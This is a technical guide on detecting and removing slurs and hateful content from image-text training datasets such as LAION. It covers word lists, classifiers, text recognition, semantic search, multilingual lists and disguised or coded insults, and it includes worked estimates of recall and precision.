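Not every image-safety model checks for hate. ShieldGemma 2, which Google recommends for building safer datasets among other uses, checks for sexually explicit content, dangerous content and violence, according to Google's *Safer and Multimodal*, so a racist cartoon with none of these could pass.

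Joint checks are also slower than text checks because the software has to download and process each image. At an assumed 50 pairs per second, one graphics card would need about a year and a half to check LAION-2B-en's 2.32 billion pairs, but less than seven minutes to check the 20,000 matches from the invented word list. It therefore makes sense to select candidates with faster methods and have a joint model judge them, with people reviewing a sample of its decisions. This approach would still miss pairs like the politician and the ape, which the faster methods never select. A team could look for some of those by also sending the joint model every pair in which an image detector finds a person and the caption names an animal.

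### Finding slurs written inside images

A slur can also appear in the image itself, for example on a protest sign, in a meme or in a screenshot of a hateful post. Such images may be common. Birhane and colleagues noticed an "overwhelming number" of screenshots in the LAION datasets, though they lacked the resources to count them.

Text recognition software finds writing in an image and converts it to text, which a team can check with the same word lists and classifiers it uses for captions. The team should store this text in a separate metadata field, because a slur on a sign needs to be handled differently from a slur in the caption. If a meme puts a slur over someone's face, deleting the image is usually better than recaptioning it, since a new caption would leave the slur in the picture. An image generator trained on the meme could learn to draw the slur along with the face.

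Software can easily miss small writing if it works on a reduced copy of the image. Google's *Model page* for PaliGemma, an image-and-text model, reports higher scores at higher resolutions on two tests that measure question answering as well as reading. On TextVQA, which has questions about writing in photographs, the model scored 55% with images of 224 × 224 pixels, 73% with 448 × 448 and 76% with 896 × 896. On DocVQA, which uses scanned documents, its score rose from 44 to 78 and then to 85 out of 100.

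Many datasets have already lost some of this detail. *DataComp* reports that its download software shrinks large images until their longest side is 512 pixels. The slogan on a meme will usually still be readable, but the text in a screenshot of a web page may not be. Teams should run text recognition before shrinking the images, or go back to the originals if the links still work.

A word list will also miss a slur if the recognition software misreads one letter, and a misread letter can turn a harmless word into a slur. Decorative lettering makes both errors more likely. Allowing one wrong letter in each match would find more slurs but also flag many ordinary words, since most short slurs are one letter away from several. A person or a joint model should check the image before the team acts on such a match.

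### What developers disclose about their text filters

Outsiders can rarely tell whether a company has taken any of these steps. Arnett and colleagues note that developers of text models have often filtered training data with proprietary classifiers that nobody else can inspect. DeepMind, for instance, filtered Gopher's training data with Google SafeSearch, which mainly detects pornography.

PaliGemma, from 2024, is one of the better-documented image-and-text models. Google lists two text filters for WebLI, its large web dataset. One removes images whose text is pornographic, vulgar or otherwise offensive. The other uses Perspective API to remove images whose text is "insulting, obscene, hateful or otherwise toxic". Google lists the same filters for PaliGemma 2. Google's page doesn't give the threshold used on the training data, the languages covered or the number of pairs removed, so readers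 can't tell how well the filters caught hateful captions. It does give a Perspective threshold of 0.8, but only for testing captions written by the finished model.

Google's descriptions of its main Gemma models are less specific. For Gemma 3, Google lists filters for child sexual abuse material and personal information, along with unspecified filtering for "content quality and safety". Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers Gemma 4, adds pornographic and violent content but doesn't mention slurs or hate. Google may still use a text filter like PaliGemma's for these models, but no one can check this from the documents.

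Other large developers disclose even less about captions. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* mentions "safety classifiers" for harmful or sensitive content without naming them. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says it prepared public image-text datasets by removing duplicates and filtering for quality and safety. Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for its image generator Muse Image mentions cleaning, filtering, summarization and ratings. Black Forest Labs' *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) for its image generator FLUX 3 mentions "preprocessing, deduplication and filtering" and links to a separate policy.

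The European Union's AI Act requires the summaries for Gemma 4, GPT-6 Astra, Muse Image and FLUX 3. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) calls for a general description of how a developer removes illegal content, with keywords and classifiers as examples. Developers don't have to give specific details about their internal practices. Many captions with slurs are probably legal, so a developer could complete this part of the template without considering them.

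According to *GPAI Training Transparency*, the AI Accountability Lab, a research group that collects developers' summaries, found 80 but could not find any for 46 other models that it believes need one. The lab grades each summary from A+ to F. For transparency, it gave Gemma 4 and GPT-6 Astra a C+, Muse Image a C and FLUX 3 a B. The grades cover the whole summary, so a good grade doesn't mean that the developer has explained its text filter.

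A useful disclosure would state the classifier and its version, the threshold for each category, the languages covered, the number of pairs removed, and the precision on a human-labeled sample. DataComp reports most of this, though not the precision, and outsiders can therefore see that its filter was weak on multilingual text and innuendo.

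## Finding missed pairs with semantic search

Word lists miss slurs that aren't on them, and classifiers raise so many false alarms that the slurs they do find are hard to pick out. Semantic search starts from captions and images that people have already confirmed as offensive and looks for others that resemble them. The matches don't have to share any words with the known examples, so the search can find an insult nobody thought to list or a racist cartoon with a harmless caption.

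### The search, step by step

1. Compute an embedding for every caption and every image with a model such as CLIP, and store it with the identifier of the image-text pair.
2. Build a nearest-neighbor index, which lets software find the embeddings closest to a query without comparing the query with all of them.
3. Choose queries from the confirmed pairs, and retrieve the nearest neighbors of each, for example the closest 100.
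4. Drop duplicates and pairs that people have already judged, and have reviewers judge the rest according to the policy.
5. Delete, recaption or label the confirmed pairs.
6. Use the newly confirmed pairs as queries, and repeat until a round finds few new cases.

Most of the computing goes into the embeddings, but a team has to compute them only once and can then use the same index for every slur and every group. If each embedding has 512 two-byte numbers, the embeddings for the captions and images of LAION-2B-en take up about 4.8 terabytes.

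The index saves time by grouping similar embeddings and searching only the groups nearest to the query, so it misses neighbors that fall just outside those groups. OpenAI had this problem when it looked for near-duplicate images in the training data of DALL·E 2, its 2022 image generator. On a small subset of the data, OpenAI found 85% of the duplicate pairs by searching within 1,024 groups. It found 97% by dividing the images in five different ways and combining the results. Duplicates are unusually close together, so a search for looser matches probably misses more.

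In *Similarity Search for Efficient Active Learning and Search of Rare Concepts*, Coleman, Chou and colleagues (2020) tested how much such a loop can find. For each of 450 rare categories in ImageNet, they started with five images from the category and 95 from outside it. They trained a simple classifier on these and used it to pick the next 100 images to label, choosing only from the neighbors of images that already had labels. After 2,000 labels, the loop had found 74.2% of the images in the average category. A version that considered all 640,000 images in every round found 74.5%, so restricting the search to neighbors barely reduced the share it found.

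On OpenImages, a more varied collection of 6.8 million photographs, both versions found only about 35% of the examples. Some categories had more than 2,000 examples, which made full recall impossible, and the examples were also more scattered. The method worked much better for compact categories such as "monster truck" than for loose ones such as "electric blue". Captions containing a slur may accompany portraits, street scenes and product photographs, so the images alone are likely to be scattered too, though copies of one racist cartoon should be much easier to find.

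The review in step 4 can be distressing. Birhane and colleagues report discomfort, nausea and headaches from examining LAION-400M, and they worked away from their offices so that coworkers wouldn't see the images. It makes sense to show reviewers the caption first and keep the image blurred until they need it.

### Text queries and image queries

A team can search with text or with an image, and the two find different things.

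| Query | Searched items | What it can find | Common false matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile caption | Captions | Reworded insults and slurs missing from the word list | Quotations, and captions that reject the insult |
| Hostile phrase | Images | Memes and cartoons with harmless captions | Ordinary pictures of the group, and screenshots full of text |
| Racist cartoon or meme | Images | Copies and variants with other captions | Harmless drawings in the same style |

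The most direct way to find slurs in captions is to compare captions with other captions, which works with any text-embedding model. Searching the images with a slur is much less useful because it tends to return ordinary portraits of the targeted group, most of which have good captions.

Searching images with hostile phrases works better when the images themselves are hateful. González-Pizarro and Zannettou (2022), in *Understanding and Detecting Hateful Content using Contrastive Learning*, tried this on 5.8 million images from 4chan's politics board. They used Perspective API to find toxic posts, split the posts into sentences, and had two people pick out which of the recurring sentences were antisemitic or Islamophobic. This gave them 420 phrases, many containing slurs. They then flagged every image whose CLIP similarity to any phrase was at least 0.3.

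After the two researchers dropped images that matched phrases of both kinds, about 92,000 remained. They judged a random 2,000 of these and found that only 27.6% were antisemitic or Islamophobic. Requiring an image to match at least ten phrases raised precision to 54.1% but left only about 21,000 images. By these figures, the stricter rule discarded more than half of the hateful images that the looser one had found.

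Precision would probably be lower on an ordinary web dataset, where hateful images are much rarer than on 4chan. González-Pizarro and Zannettou also found that CLIP did badly with long phrases, so they left out any with more than seven words. Queries should therefore be short, and a team should try several wordings. Many of the false matches in their study were screenshots containing a lot of text.

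Image queries don't depend on wording, and they suit memes, whose text often doesn't name its target. *HateSieve* (2024) describes a search for similar hateful memes that used only image embeddings for this reason. But someone has to collect hateful images first. *Textual Training for the Hassle-Free Removal of Unwanted Visual Data* (2024) avoids this by training a detector on written hate speech and applying it to images through a shared embedding space.

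### Why a close neighbor is only a candidate

Embeddings mostly capture a text's topic, and much less its author's stance. A caption that condemns a slur has the same topic as one that uses it, so their embeddings are close together.

People who reject an insult usually repeat part of it. Gligorić and colleagues compared 1,826 hateful or false statements with replies that rejected them. On average, the longest run of words shared by a statement and its reply was 3.44 words. One reply repeats the whole claim that Jews are born greedy in order to trace it to medieval stereotypes.

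Even a direct negation may hardly change an embedding. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two versions of a sentence about research grants that differ only by the words "very well". Their similarity was 0.96, and negating one of them raised it to 0.98. This is a single example, but larger tests suggest the same.

*Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval* (Sparacino, Toni and Dejl, 2026) tested whether embedding models can follow an instruction to find arguments for or against a claim. With the best of three models, 39.7% of the results concerned the right claim but took the wrong side. Adding a slower model that processes the query and each result together reduced this only to 38.5%. Further training cut these errors to 2%, but on another test set it also raised the share of results that took the right side on the wrong topic, from 5.6% to 12.9%. A team could train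 an embedding model to separate insults from quotations in the same way, but should check that the model still finds the right subject.

Writing an exception into the query doesn't help much either, since CLIP handles negation badly. A search for "cartoon of a Jewish man, not a caricature" may well return caricatures.

Images have the same problem. Mei, Chen and colleagues (2023) found in *Improving Hateful Meme Detection through Retrieval-Guided Contrastive Learning* that CLIP's embeddings aren't sensitive to the small differences that make a meme hateful, so they trained a new embedding space to reflect hatefulness. In tests, their system scored a random hateful meme above a random harmless one 87% of the time. Developers can update it by adding examples, without retraining it, which is useful when new memes appear every week.

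For these reasons, a team shouldn't delete everything within some distance of a known slur. A person has to judge the candidates, but a model can sort them first. According to *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models*, language models that accept images are typically good at simple yes-or-no questions about a picture. Such a model could, for example, check whether each candidate shows a person, and reviewers could start with those that do.

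### The 2021 audit of LAION-400M

The best-known use of semantic search on an image-text dataset is the audit by Birhane and colleagues. LAION had published LAION-400M with a search page that computed a CLIP embedding for each query and displayed the nearest images. Users began to report pornographic and violent results, even for harmless queries.

Birhane and colleagues tested the version online on September 12, 2021, with everyday words. They tried "big" and "small", nationalities such as "Indian" and "Nigerian", family words such as "Aunty", "Mummy" and "Abuela" (Spanish for grandmother), and descriptions such as "Latina". All returned images that clearly came from pornographic sites, and some results showed rape. They also compared pairs such as "school girl" and "school boy" or "African" and "European" to look for stereotypes.

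These results alone don't prove that the dataset was at fault. The page ranked images with CLIP, which has biases of its own. If CLIP links "Latina" with pornography, it could rank a few pornographic images at the top even when nearly all the dataset's images of Latina women were ordinary. LAION had also estimated that less than 1% of the dataset was unsafe.

The researchers therefore checked the metadata, which doesn't depend on CLIP's ranking. They downloaded all 32 metadata files, selected the captions containing "Desi", "Nun" or "Latina", and ran their seven-string test for sexual content on those captions and their image addresses. They also looked up how LAION had tagged those pairs.

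| Word in caption | Captions | With a sexual string | Share | Of these, tagged "NSFW" by LAION |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desi | 34,516 | 11,782 | 34.1% | 164 |
| Nun | 16,766 | 2,761 | 16.4% | 273 |
| Latina | 37,769 | 10,658 | 28.2% | 918 |

The metadata supports the conclusion that the dataset itself was a large part of the problem. It also casts doubt on LAION's tags, since only 1.4% of the suspicious "Desi" pairs were tagged as unsafe and 9,327 were tagged as "unlikely" to be unsafe. The tags and the search page both relied on CLIP, so the tags weren't an independent check on the search results.

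The shares are probably too high, however. One of the seven strings, "hot", also occurs in "photo" and "hotel", and many image addresses include a folder called "photos". Another, "rape", occurs in "grapes" and "drapes". Some of the pairs that LAION tagged as unlikely to be unsafe may therefore have been harmless. The researchers also didn't give the share for a neutral word such as "teacher", which would have shown how many matches to expect by accident. Still, accidental matches with "photo" can't easily explain why the share for "Desi" was twice that for "Nun".

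The same two checks would work for slurs, which the audit found but didn't count. Semantic search can suggest terms the team hadn't thought of, but it displays only the top results, so it can't show how common a problem is. A metadata count covers the whole dataset but finds only the strings someone chose. If a search for a group's name returns insulting images and many of the group's captions also contain slurs, the team should clean the data. If the captions look clean, people need to examine a random sample of the group's images to find out whether the search model is biased or the images are hateful even though their captions aren't.

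Google trained its image generator Imagen partly on LAION-400M, and its researchers cited the audit when explaining why they considered Imagen unsuitable for public use. *Into the LAIONs Den* (2023) reprints their explanation.

### Removal in practice

OpenAI used nearest-neighbor search to help find violent and sexual images in DALL·E 2's training data, which consisted of hundreds of millions of captioned images. The procedure could be adapted to find slurs.

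OpenAI first wrote a description of each category and collected a few hundred examples that belonged to it and a few hundred that didn't. It trained a classifier on these. To reduce false alarms, people labeled images that the classifier had flagged. Labeling flagged images couldn't reveal what the classifier was missing, so OpenAI also trained hundreds of versions of it, each on a different part of the labeled data, and tested each on the rest. This identified known violent or sexual images that the classifier tended to overlook. Software then searched the unlabeled images for their nearest neighbors, and people labeled the results. With OpenAI's computing resources, the training and searching took minutes.

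The search only helped find better training examples. The finished classifier determined which images to remove, using a threshold that favored recall over precision. It removed about 5% of the dataset, although most of those images didn't violate OpenAI's policy. It also affected captions mentioning women more than those mentioning men.

For slurs, a team could take confirmed captions that its text classifier scores as harmless and search for their neighbors. Reviewers would then spend their time mostly on captions the classifier misses, whereas searching from the most obvious insults would mostly return captions it already catches.

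Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) used a simpler procedure for Yuan-TecSwin, their Chinese-language image generator. They first ran detectors for watermarks and unsafe images. They then collected dozens of examples of illegal or meaningless images, such as QR codes and barcodes, searched for similar images and removed them. They don't mention human review or say how many images they removed. A separate filter checked the captions for bad words.

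Removing neighbors without review is reasonable for barcodes, since they look alike and a few mistakes do little harm, but it would be a bad way to remove slurs. The nearest neighbors of a portrait captioned with a slur are other portraits of similar people, so the procedure would delete pictures of the targeted group and leave the same slur in captions of unrelated images, such as landscapes.

Neither team searched for slurs, and no published work appears to use semantic search to remove them from image-text data. The closest case is OpenAI's work on GLIDE, an earlier image generator, which tried to remove hate symbols. According to *GLIDE* (2021), the researchers first used CLIP to search the dataset for particular keywords. The same approach had produced a few hundred examples for their violence filter, but it found very few relevant images for hate symbols.

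The researchers took this as a sign that their sources had already filtered such content. CLIP may also have been bad at finding it, and the search results alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. They then used a web search engine to collect pictures of swastikas and Confederate flags and trained a classifier on those. When they looked for more examples among the images the classifier scored as borderline, they found only harmless ones. Because the classifier was trained on only two symbols, they expected the filter to have a strong American and Western bias and to leave other hate symbols in the data.

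### How much a search can add

In the invented dataset, the original word list found 4,000 of the 5,000 insulting captions, so 1,000 remain among the 9.98 million captions it didn't flag.

Suppose the team picks 50 confirmed captions as queries and retrieves the 100 nearest neighbors of each. That makes 5,000 results. After it removes repeats and captions that the list had already flagged, 3,000 candidates are left, and reviewers find that 400 of them are insults. Recall rises from 80% to

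(4,000 + 400) / 5,000 = 88%

The search's precision is 400 / 3,000, or about 13%. This is lower than the word list's 20%, but the list had missed all 400 of these cases. At five seconds per caption, judging the candidates takes a little over four hours. In 3,000 randomly chosen unflagged captions, the reviewers would most likely have found no such cases.

The choice of queries strongly affects what the search finds. If 40 of the 50 contain the N-word, most of the results will concern Black people, and slurs against smaller groups will stay hidden. It is better to choose queries separately for each group and to include different kinds of captions, such as jokes, product listings and descriptions of people. The team should also use the 400 new cases as queries for another search. Some of these cases may contain terms that belong on the word list.

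When a new round finds almost nothing, the team has found nearly all the insults similar to its queries. A cluster of different insults may remain, and more rounds won't reach it unless someone supplies an example from outside the search results.

### Estimating what remains

After the search, 600 insulting captions are left among 9,977,000 that nobody has judged. They are even harder to find by random sampling than the ones the word list missed. A sample of 10,000 would be expected to contain only

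10,000 × 600 / 9,977,000 = 0.6

of them. Even before the search, when 1,000 remained, the expected number was about one. A sample taken now has a 55% chance of containing none at all.

If the team spent 14 hours reading a random sample of 10,000 captions and found no insults, they still couldn't tell a mediocre filter from a nearly perfect one. When a random sample of *n* items contains no cases, the true rate could be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. Here that is 3 in 10,000, or about 3,000 insults in the unjudged captions, so recall could be as low as 60%.

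The same rule applies to published checks. The *GLIDE* researchers tested their filters for people and for violent images on 1,024 samples each and found no misses. Each filter could still have missed up to about 0.3% of all images, or 300,000 in a dataset of 100 million. The check is fairly reassuring for people, who appear in many photographs, but much less so for anything as rare as a slur.

Reading captions similar to confirmed insults is much more productive. Suppose the 100,000 most similar unjudged captions contain 300 of the remaining 600 insults. A random sample of 2,000 from this group takes less than three hours to read and should contain about six insults, while 2,000 captions from the whole dataset would probably contain none. Since the sample is one-fiftieth of the group, the team would multiply six by 50 and estimate that the group contains 300. The true number could plausibly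 be anywhere from about 110 to 650, but the team would know that insults remain.

This estimate covers only captions close to known cases, so it is a minimum for what remains. To estimate the total, the team also has to sample distant captions and weight each group by its size. Without the weights, a search can look much better than it is. González-Pizarro and Zannettou tested ten of their phrases on 50 images from each of four similarity ranges and measured a recall of 80%. But about 90% of all similarity scores in their collection were below 0.25, while only half of the sampled images scored that low. Each hateful image missed in that half represents far more images than one found at higher similarity, so recall on the full collection could be much lower.

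The team can also estimate recall by comparing its results with captions that someone else found independently. If a community organization found 500 insulting captions in the dataset and the team had already caught 440 of them, that suggests a recall of 88%. This assumes the organization was as likely to find captions the team missed as captions the team caught. If both relied on similar word lists, they would miss the same terms, and the estimate would be too high.

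### Bias in the model that does the searching

A search can find only what its embedding model places near the query. Hong and colleagues note that CLIP learned these positions from pairs with English text. Open versions trained on LAION data are still influenced by the original CLIP, because LAION used it to select the pairs. These models may place a slur that was rare in the training data near unrelated content, and this is more likely for slurs in languages other than English.

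The model's stereotypes also affect which harmless pictures it returns. González-Pizarro and Zannettou found that CLIP matched a phrase about Muslims with a picture of a terrorist. Even with the stricter rule, precision was 57% for antisemitic images and 43% for Islamophobic ones. Some of this difference may be because they used 326 antisemitic phrases and only 94 Islamophobic ones. A team that deleted all the flagged images would have wrongly removed a larger share of those flagged as Islamophobic.

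The team can detect part of this problem by searching the images once with the slur and once with the group's ordinary name. If the results are largely the same, the model is just finding members of the group, whether or not their captions are insulting. For that group, the team should search the captions instead.

Using a second embedding model with different training data also helps, because the two are less likely to miss the same pairs. A text-only model is a good choice for captions, since it hasn't learned to connect slurs with faces, although it will have picked up other biases from its text. Teams should record precision separately for each targeted group. If the queries for a group return many false alarms, they need to be improved. If they return almost no candidates, the team should look more closely before concluding that the group's captions are clean.

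## Other languages, euphemisms and disguised spellings

Word lists, classifiers and embedding models all work best on English slurs in their usual spelling. But only about 40% of the pairs in LAION-5B are in English, and people also insult groups with coded terms, emoji and ordinary words that aren't on any list of slurs.

### Missing and translated lists

Most languages have no hate classifier. Birhane and colleagues measured hate in LAION's English captions with pysentimiento, which also has models for Spanish, Portuguese and Italian. These three languages make up only about a sixth of LAION's non-English part. Detoxify, the classifier DataComp used, covers eight languages, according to *Seamless* (2023), a report on Meta's speech translation system.

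Word lists cover many more languages. For *No Language Left Behind* (2022), a translation project, Meta compiled Toxicity-200, a set of lists of toxic terms in 200 languages. The median list has 143 entries, and the shortest has 36. The lists also include profanity, sexual terms and words for body parts, so ethnic slurs make up only part of each one.

Meta had professional translators work from an English list and let them add about 40 terms of their own. This is a poor way to collect ethnic slurs, because each country has its own targets. A Czech translator would find American slurs with no Czech equivalent and would have to use some of the additions for Czech slurs against Roma and Vietnamese people. *No Language Left Behind* acknowledges that slurs may be the hardest terms to translate, and that some translators supply a translation even when no real equivalent exists.

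Meta tested the lists on English comments that people had labeled as toxic or harmless, and on machine translations of the same comments:

| Language | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| English | 71.4% | 62.8% |
| French | 63.6% | 59.6% |
| Average of the languages that Meta's system translates fairly well | 22.8% | 56.0% |

The average list missed more than three-quarters of the toxic comments. Machine translation may have softened some of the insults, which would make the lists look worse than they are. But translated English comments contain few of the insults that native speakers would use, so the lists could miss even more in real captions.

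Precision also varies greatly by language. In *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale* (Costa-jussà, Smith and colleagues, 2022), native speakers checked translated sentences that the lists had flagged. The flag was wrong for 29 of 49 sentences in Simplified Chinese and 427 of 1,192 in Persian, but for only 1 of 898 in French and none of 1,827 in Spanish. The good results may not carry over to captions, because the sentences came from templates such as "I am a disabled parent", which leave little room for harmless double meanings. In a collection of more ordinary sentences, the lists flagged very few, and the speakers confirmed only five as toxic across all the languages checked.

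Starting from each language's own insults is better. Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues (2025) did this for some of the 15 African languages in *AfriHate*, their collection of hateful and abusive tweets. They asked native speakers for keywords, and social media influencers shared an anonymous form with their followers, which brought in terms from people with more varied backgrounds. Native speakers then checked the lists.

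### Classifiers for languages with little data

Muhammad and colleagues also had native speakers label the tweets as hateful, abusive or neutral, and used them to compare classifiers. They report F1, which combines precision and recall into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A model trained on all 15 languages had an average F1 of 78 out of 100 across the three categories. It scored 91 in Swahili but only 69 in Nigerian Pidgin, although Pidgin had the second-largest training set. GPT-4o, now an old model, averaged about 62 without examples and about 71 with 20 examples.

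For hateful tweets alone, whether a trained model or GPT-4o did better depended on the language. The Yoruba data included only 150 hateful tweets, and a model trained on Yoruba alone had an F1 of 7 for hate, against 53 for GPT-4o. In Hausa, the trained model scored 80 and GPT-4o 41. A team with few labeled captions in a language should therefore try a general language model before training a classifier.

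A classifier can also transfer what it learns from one language to others. Meta's *MuTox* (2024) detects toxicity in speech and text. According to *Seamless*, a version trained only on English and Spanish ranked toxic items above harmless ones in 19 languages nearly as well as a version trained on more of those languages. On transcribed speech, MuTox improved recall by almost 30% over word lists at the same precision, but that precision averaged only 32%. A model that has learned to detect hostility from English and Spanish is also unlikely to recognize a rare Igbo slur in an otherwise neutral caption.

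Muhammad and colleagues say models trained on AfriHate should not remove content automatically, and that native or near-native speakers should check the results. The same advice makes sense for captions in any language the team can't read.

### A slur in one language, a color in another

"Negro" is an outdated and often offensive word for Black people in English, but it is the ordinary word for "black" in Spanish. A Spanish shop will use "vestido negro" as the caption for a black dress. Suppose a dataset has 500 English captions that use the word for people and 20,000 Spanish captions that use it for a color. An English word list applied to everything would have a precision of

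500 / (500 + 20,000) = 2.4%

If the team applies the entry only to captions labeled as English or undetermined, and the language software labels 95% of the Spanish captions correctly, the list flags only 1,000 of the Spanish captions. Precision then rises to 500 / 1,500, or 33%. Many of the remaining mistakes will be short captions with an English brand name, such as "Nike Air Max negro". A model that examines the image can clear most of these, since the picture shows a product such as a shoe.

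A word's meaning can depend on the region, so a language label isn't always enough to interpret it. Muhammad and colleagues found that most of the Hausa tweets they had collected using hateful keywords were harmless. One keyword was "aboki", which means "friend" in northern Nigeria but can be an insult in the south. If it appears in an English caption from Nigeria, the label "English" doesn't show which meaning the writer intended. An entry for such a word needs a region as well as a language, and a reviewer who knows both uses should check any match.

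### Word endings, scripts and mixed languages

In languages with many word endings, a list of dictionary forms can miss slurs in the most typical captions. The Czech word for "man" is "muž", but "photograph of a man" is "fotografie muže". If a slur took the same endings, a whole-word search for its dictionary form would miss it in every caption that begins with "photograph of". Toxicity-200's Czech list has 2,534 entries largely because it includes such forms. The alternative is to reduce each word in the caption to its dictionary form, as the museum vocabulary's software does, but this may fail for slang that the software doesn't cover.

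Chinese and Thai don't put spaces between words, so the simplest method is to search for the slur anywhere in the text. This causes the same false matches as substring matching in English. For example, an insulting old name for China is also the second half of a Chinese word for Indochina. Software can split the text into words first, but it may split an unfamiliar slur in the wrong place. Either way, the list needs exceptions written by someone who reads the language.

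Some failures are programming mistakes. Costa-jussà and colleagues had to leave out 27 languages, including Hindi, Bengali, Tamil and Thai, because their software couldn't separate the words reliably. Hindi, Bengali and Tamil put spaces between words, but the software split text at "non-word characters" and probably counted the vowel signs of these scripts among them, which would cut words into pieces. Splitting at spaces and punctuation would avoid this. A quick test is to check, for each language, that the program flags a caption containing a listed term.

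People also write many languages in more than one script. Moroccan Arabic appears in both Arabic and Latin letters, and Hindi speakers often type Hindi in Latin letters, with no standard spelling. A list in one script misses slurs written in the other, so the team should add the common Latin spellings or convert both the list and the captions to one script. Latin spellings can also match harmless words in other languages. For example, "sala", a common Hindi insult that literally means "brother-in-law", is also the Spanish word for a living room.

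Captions that mix languages are harder to filter because each caption gets only one language label. Muhammad and colleagues found that existing language detectors did badly on African social media posts, partly because the posts mixed languages and scripts, so they trained their own. When a caption's label has low confidence, a team can run the slur lists for all the languages likely to occur together, such as Hindi and English, and have a model or reviewer check the matches.

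### Ways to disguise an insult

Disguised insults are probably less common in alt-text than on social media, because people writing alt-text don't expect a filter. They matter more in captions taken from social networks and in text inside memes and screenshots. The right method for handling them depends on the type of disguise.

| Disguise | Example | What can catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Altered spelling | A digit or Cyrillic letter in place of a Latin letter | A word list, after software restores the usual letters |
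| Coded term | "Jogger" for a Black person | A word list to find the term, then a model that knows the coded meaning and can see the image |
| Emoji | A monkey after a Black footballer's name | A list of emoji, then a joint check of caption and image |
| Former euphemism | "Colored" for a Black person | A word list with dates and countries, then a check of the meaning |
| Insult with no bad word | "Muslim near explosives" | Stereotype patterns or a classifier, then a joint check |

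Altered spellings are the easiest to handle. Before matching, the program copies the caption, replaces look-alike characters in the copy with the usual letters, and removes symbols inserted between letters. A Cyrillic "а", for example, looks like a Latin "a" but has a different code. These changes also cause false matches, since a product code can turn into a slur when the program reads 1 as "i" and 3 as "e". Matches found only in the copy should therefore go to review.

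Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026) tested how well newer language models recognize disguised expressions in *Beyond Surface Forms*. They sorted the expressions into 11 types by how a reader recovers the meaning, such as from sound, a code or an emoji. They then had the models look for such expressions in 2,000 posts from TikTok and Bluesky, with and without a description of the types. The posts cover coded language in general, including terms for sex and drugs, so the results don't measure slur detection directly.

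The description raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 78.5% to 84.3%, but raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's only from 82.2% to 83.2%. With it, GPT-5.4 found 94% of the posts with altered spellings, 93% of those with emoji or other symbols, 76% of those with sound-alike words, and 71% of those that gave an ordinary expression a new meaning. Recall for codes with a fixed rule, such as numbers that stand for letters, rose from 59% to 95%, one of the biggest improvements. It therefore helps to tell a model which kinds of disguise to look for.

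Accuracy was generally lower on 800 Chinese reviews from Google Maps. Given the same description, Sonnet 4.6 classified 80.7% of them correctly, GPT-5.4 70.0% and DeepSeek V4 62.9%. GPT-5.4 located 36% of the coded expressions in the Chinese reviews, compared with 62% in the English posts.

These models would also raise too many false alarms if used to search a whole dataset. Coded language appeared in 44.8% of the English posts, and the published figures imply that GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged about 10% of the rest. At that rate, 10 million captions without coded language would produce about a million false alarms, though captions may be less confusing than TikTok posts.

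### Coded terms, emoji and former euphemisms

A dog whistle is a phrase that sounds innocent to most people but carries a hidden message for some. Kruk, Marchini and colleagues (2024), in *Silent Signals, Loud Impact*, tested whether language models could find dog whistles in 100 sentences, half of which contained one. Given a few examples, Google's Gemini did best. It was right 86.7% of the time about whether a sentence contained a dog whistle, 75.5% about which term it was, and 73.5% about what it meant. Online workers scored 66.8%, 49.0% and 47.3%.

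The researchers considered this too unreliable, so they gave the models an easier task. Each model received a term, its coded meaning and about ten sentences containing the term, and had to pick out those that used it in that sense. GPT-4 did best, especially when the researchers kept only answers that stayed the same over several runs. They used this method to build Silent Signals, a dataset of 16,550 coded uses of 298 terms, taken from Reddit and the US Congress.

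A team can apply the same two steps to captions. A word list finds every caption with "jogger", which some racists use in place of the N-word, and a model whose instructions explain the coded meaning judges each one. Nearly all the matches will be about runners or sweatpants. The image often shows which meaning is intended. If it shows a Black man running in a park, "jogger" is an ordinary description, but if he is giving a speech in a suit, the caption is suspicious.

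Whether an emoji is offensive can also depend on the image. A monkey emoji is harmless under a zoo photograph but racist under a portrait of a Black footballer. *The Hidden Language of Harm* (2025) sorts emoji in offensive posts by their role, from being the offense itself to being unrelated to it. Cleaning the text before the search can remove emoji and the three pairs of parentheses that antisemites put around a name to mark someone as Jewish.

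Euphemisms can become insults when people transfer their contempt from a group's old name to its polite new one. "Colored" was a respectful word in 1910, when the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People adopted its name. It is now offensive in the United States, but in South Africa "Coloured" is still an accepted name for a group. An entry should therefore record when and where the word is offensive. In captions, the word mostly describes pencils and glass, so software should flag it only before words for people. For an archive photograph, the usual treatment for outdated names applies.

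### Insults with no bad word

Some insults combine a neutral name for a group with a degrading object or act. For example, "a Muslim near explosives" contains no word that belongs on a list of slurs. *TIDIER* (Mana, Pawar and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that looks for such combinations in requests to image generators.

TIDIER stores its knowledge as a graph with 49 concepts, most of them groups such as Muslims or gay men, each with a neutral name. The graph links 679 slurs, euphemisms and coded terms to these concepts. It also has 31 stereotype patterns, each consisting of a subject, a relation and a type of object, such as Muslims + near + weapons. The researchers wrote seven patterns by hand and extracted the other 24 from collections of hate speech, keeping only combinations of relation and object that occurred at least 20 times.

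The system checks a prompt in three steps:

1. It looks for listed terms and replaces them with the group's neutral name.
2. It breaks the prompt into subject, relation and object, and compares them with the patterns. If all three parts match, it replaces the whole phrase, for example with "a Muslim person walking through an airport".
3. If neither step finds anything, it compares the embedding of the whole prompt with those of the concepts.

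Mana and colleagues tested this on 400 prompts with explicit hate, 400 with implied hate and 200 harmless ones. Matching terms alone gave an F1 of 0.91 for explicit hate but only 0.41 for implied hate. Adding the patterns raised the F1 for implied hate to 0.79, and the embedding step raised it to 0.81. Replacing only the subject left 76% of the stereotypes intact, while replacing the whole phrase left 8%. This suggests that removing one word from a hostile caption often isn't enough.

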